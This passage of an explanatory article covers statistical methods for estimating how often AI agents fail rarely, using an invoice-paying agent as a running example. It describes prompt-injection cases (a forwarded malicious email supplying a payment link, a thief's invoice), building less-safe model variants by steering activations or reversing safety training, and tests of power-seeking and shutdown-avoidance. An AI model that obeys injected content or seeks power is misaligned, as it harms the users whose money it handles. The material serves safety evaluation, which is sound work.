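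|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tasks | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $6,000 |
| 2,000 tasks | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | $60,000 |
| 200 tasks | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | $600,000 |

If the tester assumes a rate of one in 2,000 and the true rate is one in 200, the estimate is ten times too low. Doing 100,000 runs would make the estimate very precise, but it would still be ten times too low.

It is usually much easier to measure how often a situation occurs than how often the agent fails. A year of the company's old mail should contain about 60 emails like the thief's, enough to measure their frequency to within about 30%. But somebody has to recognize those emails, and thieves may write more often once they learn that an agent pays the invoices.

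When nobody knows the frequency, a tester can report results for several possible values. *SCARCE* (2026) presents a method for estimating how often a chat model breaks its safety rules across a population of users, with the share of hostile users as an explicit setting.

The test emails must also resemble real ones. If an auditor rewrote the thief's email until the agent paid, the final version may be more convincing than anything a real thief sends. Nobody can say how often an email that convincing arrives, so the company can't simply weight the failures its steered search found. It would do better to collect a range of realistic emails before seeing how the agent responds to any of them.

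If an earlier version of a system is already in use, its developer can draw tests from real traffic instead of guessing at frequencies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used a uniform sample of such traffic to predict how often a new model would misbehave. For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. Its estimate of the new rate was closer than the previous rate in 8 of 11 such categories, but in only 3 of 9 categories that changed less. The estimates can be wrong if traffic has changed since the sample was taken or if the test environment differs from the real one. Like other random testing, this approach works best for fairly common misbehavior.

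### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An agent that never fails in a test may still be more likely to fail in some situations than in others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues use such differences to forecast failures that the test was too small to show. They call each query's probability of producing a failure its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe if a tester tries it once.

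The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger. In this invented example, a tester has 1,000 queries, which is enough to measure the first two rows. The other rows are forecasts.

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | −1.81 |
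| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | −1.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | −1.00 |

The score is −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. On this scale the pattern is a straight line, and each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.4. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in real use.

The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method was tested on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. A tenfold error is large,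 but without a forecast a tester would know only that no failures had appeared in the test.

In most of these experiments, the researchers could compute the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model, without sampling any responses. The probability of a wrong payment at the end of a 20-step run can't be computed this way. The researchers also tried estimating probabilities by repeated sampling, which took at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. If the invoice company ran 1,000 tasks 100 times each, computing would cost $200,000, and most tasks with a failure rate well below 1% would still show no failures.

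Jones and colleagues also forecast "misaligned actions", such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. But the model only chose between two described actions in a multiple-choice question, so these results don't show that the method works for agents that carry out actions.

### When forecasts are too high or too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out mathematically where the errors in these forecasts come from. Chance usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but on average it is somewhat rarer than that. Scores therefore seem to rise faster than they do, which makes the line too steep.

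An earlier version of the work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls this the "safety-favorable direction". The later version warns that the excess is not a reliable safety margin, because its size varies from model to model. The true scores may also curve away from the line, making the forecast too high if they level off or too low if they curve upward.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test contains no example of a rare, risky kind of input. If the invoice company draws 1,000 tasks at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the thief's email. About five such emails will still arrive every month, and improving the line fitted to the other tasks can't account for them, because the test has no information about them.

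Forecasts for real conversations can also be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts that carried a toxicity label and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

The forecasts were also tested on an agent that moves around a grid, looking for a goal and avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps and the rest had none. A test of 96 layouts would usually include none with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 would include about three. This agent acts step by step, as an invoice agent does, but it isn't a language model and has no tools.

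Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until forecasts about it become accurate. On the grid, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and also improved the agent's performance. But training can make a forecast more accurate by making the model worse. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, a trial without safeguards cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They then blocked changes that would improve the forecast by raising the risk. With that safeguard, training greatly reduced both the error and the leaks. They still recommend checking the trained model with measurements that weren't used in training.

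### Sampling from a less safe model

Testing the agent in risky situations does little to expose garbled account numbers, but importance sampling can still help if the tester makes the agent's choices riskier instead.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with chat models. A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between reading a text and choosing the next token. Adding a suitable set of numbers to the activations makes harmful replies more likely. The researchers sampled replies from this less safe version and weighted each one:

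weight = probability of the reply under the original model / its probability under the less safe version

Suppose the less safe version gives a particular harmful reply one time in ten, and the original gives it one time in 10,000. The weight is 0.001. About 50 of 500 samples from the less safe version would be harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling would.

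Each of these estimates applies to a single query. Even a rewording with no hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a company would still need to know which wordings its agent will receive, and how often.

Importance sampling can also give a badly wrong estimate if the less safe version fails in different ways from the original, even though its estimates are correct on average. Suppose the invoice agent enters a wrong account number on one plain invoice in 10,000. In half of these errors it swaps two digits, and in the other half it copies the previous supplier's number. Suppose the less safe version swaps digits on one invoice in five but copies the previous number on only one in a million. A test of 1,000 runs will almost always show about 200 swaps and no copying, which gives an estimate of one in 20,000, half the true rate. About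 once in 1,000 such tests, a single copied number will appear. Its weight of 50 will push the estimate to about 5%, 500 times the true rate.

To avoid this, the less safe version should make every way of failing more common by about the same factor. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, but penalized it for moving too far from the original. They strengthened the penalty when the weights became too uneven. Strengthening the penalty helps only with ways of failing that appear during training, because those the copy never produces can't affect the weights.

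The method worked on much rarer events than Angell and colleagues had studied. For some events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. The method reduced total computing, including the training of the copy, by a factor of more than 800.

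However, each of these events was the appearance of a particular word in a short text from a small model. When three words had to appear in a given order, the method reduced computing by at most a factor of 35, and for the more common combinations it used more computing than plain sampling. The method may therefore help less with testing agents, since many of their failures also require several things to happen in one run.

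In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended a model with a less safe variant, measured how often the blends failed where failures were common, and extended the trend to estimate the original model's failure rate. This took 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling. A model's developer may already have a less safe variant, the model before safety training.

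Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated rare failure rates by reversing the effect of safety training, past the original starting point, until failures became common. In one test, a model had to complete a line of code that compares two secret values. An ordinary comparison can leak information through its timing, so the safe way takes the same time whatever the values are. At one strength of reversal, 124 of 1,024 completions were unsafe. The researchers used the probabilities of those 124 completions to calculate how fast the failure rate was changing, then worked back to the rate for the safety-trained model. Across all their tests, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. They needed about 1,000 labeled runs to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, where direct measurement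 can take hundreds of thousands.

### Giving more runs to promising beginnings

In Weighted Ensemble, the tester leaves the model unchanged and spends more of the budget on partial outputs that seem likely to end in failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted the method from physics simulations. A small example with 100 replies would go like this:

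1. The model writes the beginnings of 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01.
2. A program groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. Suppose 2 look risky and 98 look harmless.
3. The program copies the risky beginnings until there are 50 of them and cuts the harmless ones to 50. The total weight of each group stays the same, so each risky copy now has a weight of 0.02 / 50, or 0.0004.
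4. The model continues all 100, and the program regroups them at later checkpoints.
5. At the end, the program adds up the weights of the replies that failed. If 10 of the risky copies fail and nothing else does, the estimate is 0.004, or one in 250.

Weights would also solve the problem of counting failures across the branches of a Petri run if the agent continued from the same point in the same situation each time. If the auditor changes the situation on each branch, weights would work only if someone knew how often each change would occur in real use.

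The savings depend on how well the program detects a risky beginning. In a test with a small story-writing model, about one story in 80,000 was toxic. The best grouping, which used the model's activations early in the story and a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient. An invoice agent might provide a clearer signal, such as a transfer form filled in with a new account number but not yet sent.

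Weighted Ensemble's main advantage may be that its samples remain useful if the team changes its definition of failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure from 5 to 3 and reused the same samples. Two methods that had focused their sampling on the original definition gave estimates about 60% off the true value, while four versions of Weighted Ensemble were off by 1% to 14%. Safety teams often change their definitions after reading their first failures, so reusing samples could save them a second round of sampling.

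### Which methods could work for an agent with tools

The table lists what researchers tested each method on and what access to the model it needs.

| Method | Tested on | Saving | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Chat replies and multiple-choice answers | Forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as tested | Output probabilities, or many repeated samples |
| Angell and colleagues | Chat replies | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Activations |
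| Yang and colleagues | Short texts from small models | Over 800 times less computing for some very rare words | The full model, to train a copy |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Harmful behavior of a small language model | 30 times fewer runs | Token probabilities from the model and a less safe variant |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Short pieces of code | About 1,000 labeled runs instead of up to hundreds of thousands | Token probabilities from before and after safety training |
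| Liu, Didier and colleagues | Stories and replies to harmful requests | About 2 times fewer samples at best in the main story test | Activations, or only a score for partial outputs |

None of these tests involved an agent calling tools. Long runs make reweighting difficult, because the weight of a run is the product of one probability ratio for each token the agent writes. If the two versions of the agent differ in probability by 1% at each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. The tools' replies don't add to this problem, because a tool responds in the same way to both versions and its probabilities cancel out.

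Weighted Ensemble avoids these ratios, but it has to copy half-finished runs, including their environments. This is easy when the environment is a mock bank written in code, because a program can duplicate its balance and payment history, but impossible when it is a real bank.

Testers also have to decide how heavily to weigh overestimates and underestimates of the failure rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a very small model's most likely next token. The paper's own method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more. A company deciding whether to release an agent that can move money should probably prefer a method that tends to overestimate,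 since a needless delay usually costs less than repeated theft.

The invoice company probably rents its model from a developer and can't change the model's activations or train a less safe copy. It can still weight situations by how often they occur, since that requires no access to the model's internals. Suppose its search found ten distinct failures that survived checking. If code can judge the results, 500 runs per failure across a representative set of situations would cost $10,000 at $2 a run. The company would multiply each failure's rate by how often its situations occur each month, then add the ten results to estimate how often these failures will occur each month. The estimate leaves out any failures the search didn't find.

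## Working out what the search has missed

After checking, the invoice company had about ten distinct failures from its 10,000 simulated runs. It now wants to know how many it missed. It can't tell from the number of runs, because they could cover 10,000 different situations or repeat one forged invoice with 10,000 different amounts.

### Counting kinds of failure instead of tests

The company can't list every possible failure, because its agent can call its tools in any order and type any name, amount or message, and the mailbox can contain any text. The company therefore has to measure the search's coverage against something smaller than the full set of failures, such as another set of tests.

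Large numbers of tests can still leave obvious gaps. Li and colleagues counted seven test suites that mainly test an agent's memory, but none checks whether the agent loses a safety instruction when it summarizes a long run. Testing can also produce a harmful run without anyone noticing the harm. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded agent runs and confirmed 170 failures of a type that standard checks don't detect.

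Counting distinct kinds of failure is more useful, but then someone has to decide when two failures are of the same kind. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by cause. If two agents fail to deliver a report, one may have stopped before saving it while the other tried to save it and couldn't. Those are different kinds of failure because they need different fixes.

To test a suspected cause, the system builds at least three new tasks that keep the cause but change details such as the subject or the file format. If the same error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, the system treats it as a habit of the agent. If it never recurs, the system attributes it to the original task.

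Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and the software around it, and sorted them into 536 kinds. A stricter standard for how alike the failures in a group must be would split broad groups into narrower ones, so two teams can compare their counts only if they sort in the same way.

False positives have to be removed before failures are counted. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), human reviewers confirmed only 19 of 312 automatically identified failures.

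### Checking one set of tests with another

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, present SafeAudit, a system that looks for gaps in existing test suites. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and writes 25 patterns. Each is a sequence of tool calls with a step that could go wrong, such as a contact search that returns two people.
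2. The model turns each pattern into 20 situations with different users and details, which makes 500 in total.
3. For each case in the existing suite, a model writes a rule that would have prevented the failure, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". A program selects a small set of rules that covers the suite's cases, and people remove duplicates. This leaves 7 to 20 rules for each environment.
4. The system adds the rules to the agent's instructions one after another and reruns the new situations. Any situation that the judge now rates safe drops out.
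5. The share of the 500 situations that are still unsafe after the last rule is the uncovered rate.

If a rule learned from an old case prevents a new failure, the old suite in effect already covered that failure. One failure that the old rules didn't prevent involved an invoice. The user wanted the agent to reply to an email and use the payment link in that email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a forwarded, possibly malicious email.

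Chen and colleagues audited three suites, using four environments from each and three inexpensive models as the agent. The table averages the uncovered rates over the four environments.

| Existing suite | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

The paper's headline result is that existing suites leave more than 20% of unsafe behavior uncovered. The uncovered share averages 31% across all 36 combinations of environment and model, but it ranges from 5.6% to 78.0%. It exceeds 20% in only 19 combinations, none of which involve AgentHarm.

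These are percentages of the situations that SafeAudit wrote. Nobody knows how many failures are possible, so we can't conclude that the suites miss a fifth of them.

### What the uncovered rate depends on

The rate depends on which program writes the new situations. In the email environment, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it was 56.4% for SafeAudit's situations, 40.0% for a version of *SIRAJ* (2025), which starts from categories of risk, and 31.8% when a model simply listed ways the agent might fail. SafeAudit's instructions tell the model to discard patterns that simple rules would block, which pushes its rate up.

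The choice of agent matters at least as much. In five Agent-SafetyBench environments, the uncovered rate was 7% to 13% for GPT-5 and 28% to 46% for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues think GPT-5 is better at applying a rule to cases the rule doesn't mention. A weak agent can also score well by accident. Of the three inexpensive models, Llama 3.1 8B had by far the lowest average rate on Agent-SafetyBench, but it completed only 56% to 72% of harmless tasks even without the added rules. It may have failed in some risky situations before it could do harm.

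With a second judge, the email rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, and the rate in a banking environment rose from 37.8% to 43.6%. Changing the order of the rules typically moved the rates by another 5 to 9 percentage points. SafeAudit found more than simple prompting did under both judges, so its advantage is more reliable than any single percentage.

The procedure probably misses failures that happen only some of the time, because it drops a situation the first time the agent handles it safely. The email environment has 12 rules, so the agent must fail in all 12 reruns for a situation to be kept. If the agent fails in a situation 90% of the time and no rule helps, that situation has only a 28% chance of being kept.

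Chen and colleagues also increased the number of situations from 10 to 100. The uncovered rate rose and then leveled off, which they interpret as a sign that the search was approaching broader coverage. But a level rate shows only that the agent fails in new situations about as often as in earlier ones. It could be failing in a new way each time or repeating one mistake.

The invoice company could still use the method to check its own search. It would write rules that prevent its ten confirmed failures, give the agent those rules, and test it in 500 new situations written by a different program. Any failures that remain are good candidates for the next search.

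### Estimating the chance of something new

How often each kind of failure has turned up is also a clue to how many kinds the search has missed. If most kinds have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find, but if most have turned up many times, there are probably few common ones left.

The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. Alan Turing developed it while breaking the Enigma codes in the Second World War, and it can give the chance that the next animal a biologist catches will belong to a new species. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied it to software testing. For agents, it becomes

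chance that the next run shows an unseen kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of runs

Suppose the company sorts its 49 finds into 15 kinds. Seven kinds have appeared once, three twice, and the other five account for the remaining 36 finds. The estimate is 7/10,000, or about one run in 1,430.

This works because we can treat any one of the 10,000 runs as if it hadn't happened yet. That run would show a new kind of failure only if no other run showed the same kind, which is true of exactly seven runs.

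The estimate is rough, because a repeat of the search could easily produce anywhere from 3 to 12 kinds seen once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for N independent runs that holds however common or rare the different kinds are. With probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, this is about 5 percentage points, or 70 times the estimate. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the company shouldn't treat 0.07% as a proven limit.

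A chance of 0.07% could come from one unseen kind of failure that occurs that often, or from 700 kinds that each occur once in a million runs. Ecologists estimate the minimum number of unseen species by squaring the number of species seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. The company saw seven kinds of failure once and three kinds twice, which gives 49/6, so it has probably missed at least eight kinds.

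The estimate applies only to further runs that use the same program to write the situations. If that program never writes a situation in which the bookkeeper is on holiday, the estimate leaves out every failure that requires one. The estimate also assumes that the program draws every situation in the same way, whereas a search that follows up promising results keeps changing what it tries. The company should therefore keep the program's settings constant for a separate batch of runs and base the estimate on that batch.

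According to Kaur, a test supports conclusions about real use only if it has enough runs, its situations match those in real use, and good results extend beyond the particular cases tested. More runs from the same program help only with the first requirement.

If a search has found no failures, the company can count kinds of behavior instead. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate then gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test will expose an error. For example, if 40 sequences of tool calls have each appeared once in 10,000 runs, the chance of a new sequence is about 0.4%. But this bounds the chance of a failure only if every failure involves a new sequence, and a payment to the wrong account can use the same sequence as a correct one.

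### Why each new kind costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the amount of computing needed to find software bugs grows. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to make it crash. They used more than four years of computing time to fuzz nearly 300 open-source programs, and calculated what would have happened if more machines had generated inputs faster.

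The time needed to find the same bugs falls in proportion to the number of machines used. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to find the same number of vulnerabilities in one set of programs would fall from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. Finding new bugs takes many more machines. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then finds five more in a month with 2.5 million. Finding another five in a month would take at least 250 million machines.

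The same thing would happen to the invoice company if its most common kind of failure occurred in one run in 1,000 and each further kind were half as common as the one before. It would probably find the first four kinds in 10,000 runs. It would need about 20,000 runs to find the fifth, 40,000 for the sixth and 640,000 for the tenth. At $1 a run, going from nine kinds to ten would cost $320,000.

This pattern depends on a few kinds of failure being common and many being very rare. If the agent can instead misdirect a payment in 1,000 ways, each occurring once in a million runs, then 10,000 runs will reveal about ten of them and 20,000 about twenty. Each new kind costs about $1,000 to find until the search has found a large share of them.

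Nobody appears to have tested Böhme and Falk's result on language-model agents, so the company can't assume that its own costs will grow in this way. The 536 kinds of failure in *ProbeAgent* occurred only 2.3 times each on average, which suggests that many kinds are rare, but the study didn't measure how discoveries slow down as runs increase.

A search that seems to have stopped finding new things can also start finding them again. When Böhme and Falk kept testing a program called libxml2 for three months, the search suddenly began to reach new parts of the code faster.

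Improving the search may work better than enlarging it. Security researchers who commented on the findings argued that better ways of generating inputs can cut the cost by orders of magnitude. Another 10,000 runs would cost the invoice company $10,000, not counting the cost of reviewing the flags. For the same money, a bookkeeper at $100 an hour could spend 100 hours describing strange cases for the program to try.

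### When the testers share a blind spot

A language model may write the test situations, simulate the tools and judge the runs. If one model, or several closely related ones, fills all three roles, the same gap in knowledge can hide a failure at each stage. For example, a model might treat the word "verified" beside an account number as proof that the account is genuine. It would then be unlikely to write a situation that tests whether the agent wrongly trusts that word. If it happened to include the word while simulating the contact list, it would probably also approve the payment when judging the run.

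Running the same model more times won't necessarily reveal the attacks it tends not to try. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had several models attack the same deliberately weak computer system, 400 times in all. Gemini Flash-Lite was the most reliable, with full success in 85% of its runs, but it never reused a stolen password on another service. A company that relied on it for testing could miss every attack that depends on this step.

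Programs that tend to miss the same failures can also make a search look complete. Suppose one program finds 15 kinds of failure and a second finds 12, including 9 that the first also found. The second program found 9 of the first one's 15, or 60%, so if it finds 60% of all kinds, there are 12/0.6 = 20 in total. Together the programs have found 18, which leaves about two. This calculation assumes that the programs search independently. If they instead use versions of the same model and 11 of the second program's 12 kinds overlap, the same calculation gives a total of about 16. The programs have found 16, so nothing seems to be left, even though both may have missed another 20 kinds.

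Published tests often use the same or related models in more than one role. In SafeAudit, GPT-5-mini wrote test situations and also helped decide which failures were new. When Li and colleagues ran AgentHarm, GPT-5.4 was the judge and also tied with another model for the best score, and they warn that this could have biased its result. ODCV-Bench has a better method, which takes the median score from four judges and leaves out any judge from the same family as the model under test.

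The invoice company can use different model families for the three roles and use code to check the payments. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may still share some gaps. Incident reports and the bookkeeper's experience provide ideas from outside any model.

### Different suites test different risks

Li and colleagues ranked twelve models by safety on four test suites and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

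The suites measure different risks, so this doesn't mean that any of them is wrong. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target, and AgentDojo and InjecAgent test for indirect prompt injection. Ten models also resisted all of InjecAgent's attacks, so it can't rank them against each other. The calculation of W leaves out one model, which couldn't finish AgentHarm.

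Rankings were much more consistent within a single risk. Across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, including a bank and a travel service, the models ranked in nearly the same order. A thorough search for one risk may therefore reveal a good deal about that risk in other settings, but there is no evidence that it reveals much about other risks. The invoice company should keep a separate Good–Turing estimate for each risk, and it still has to look for leaked payment lists even if it has searched thoroughly for payments to thieves.

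### When to stop

*WM-Cov* (2026), which concerns simulated driving, proposes stopping only when several conditions hold at once. Over a recent stretch of tests, coverage must have almost stopped growing, new kinds of valid failure must be very scarce, and the uncertainty about the failure rate must be small. The simulator must also be producing few false results, and every required condition must have been tested. The invoice company could adapt this as follows:

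1. Before the search, list the conditions it must include, such as every tool and every pair of the 20 unusual conditions. Keep going until the search has tried them all.
2. Fix the program's settings and run 5,000 more situations. If any of them shows a new kind of severe failure, run another 5,000. If none does, the rule of three puts the chance of one below 6 in 10,000 runs of that program.
3. Repeat the second step with a program that uses a different model family, and again with a bookkeeper's ideas as seeds.
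4. Stop when finding the next kind would cost more than it is likely to save.

The last step requires an estimate of what it costs to find each new kind of failure. At one new kind per 1,430 runs, the runs cost $1,430, reviewing their flags costs about $2,500, and rebuilding the situation costs another $2,000. If the check confirms two-thirds of new kinds, each confirmed kind costs about $8,900. That price is well worth paying to find a failure that loses $60,000 a year, like the payments to the thief, but not to find a rounding error that loses a few hundred dollars. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes a similar rule in software debugging that weighs the expected number of remaining bugs against the cost of testing.

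The company shouldn't rely on the Good–Turing estimate alone to decide when to stop searching. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a stopping rule based on this estimate can end a search too early, because the estimate varies a lot in small samples. After 50 runs without a failure, for example, the estimate is zero, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

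*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends recording the remaining uncertainty and monitoring the system in use. The company could list the conditions it never tried and compare each real failure with the kinds it already knows. If four of the first ten real failures are of kinds the search never found, the search has probably missed a large share of the failures that occur in practice, even if its Good–Turing estimate was low. The company should then reopen the search, starting from those four.
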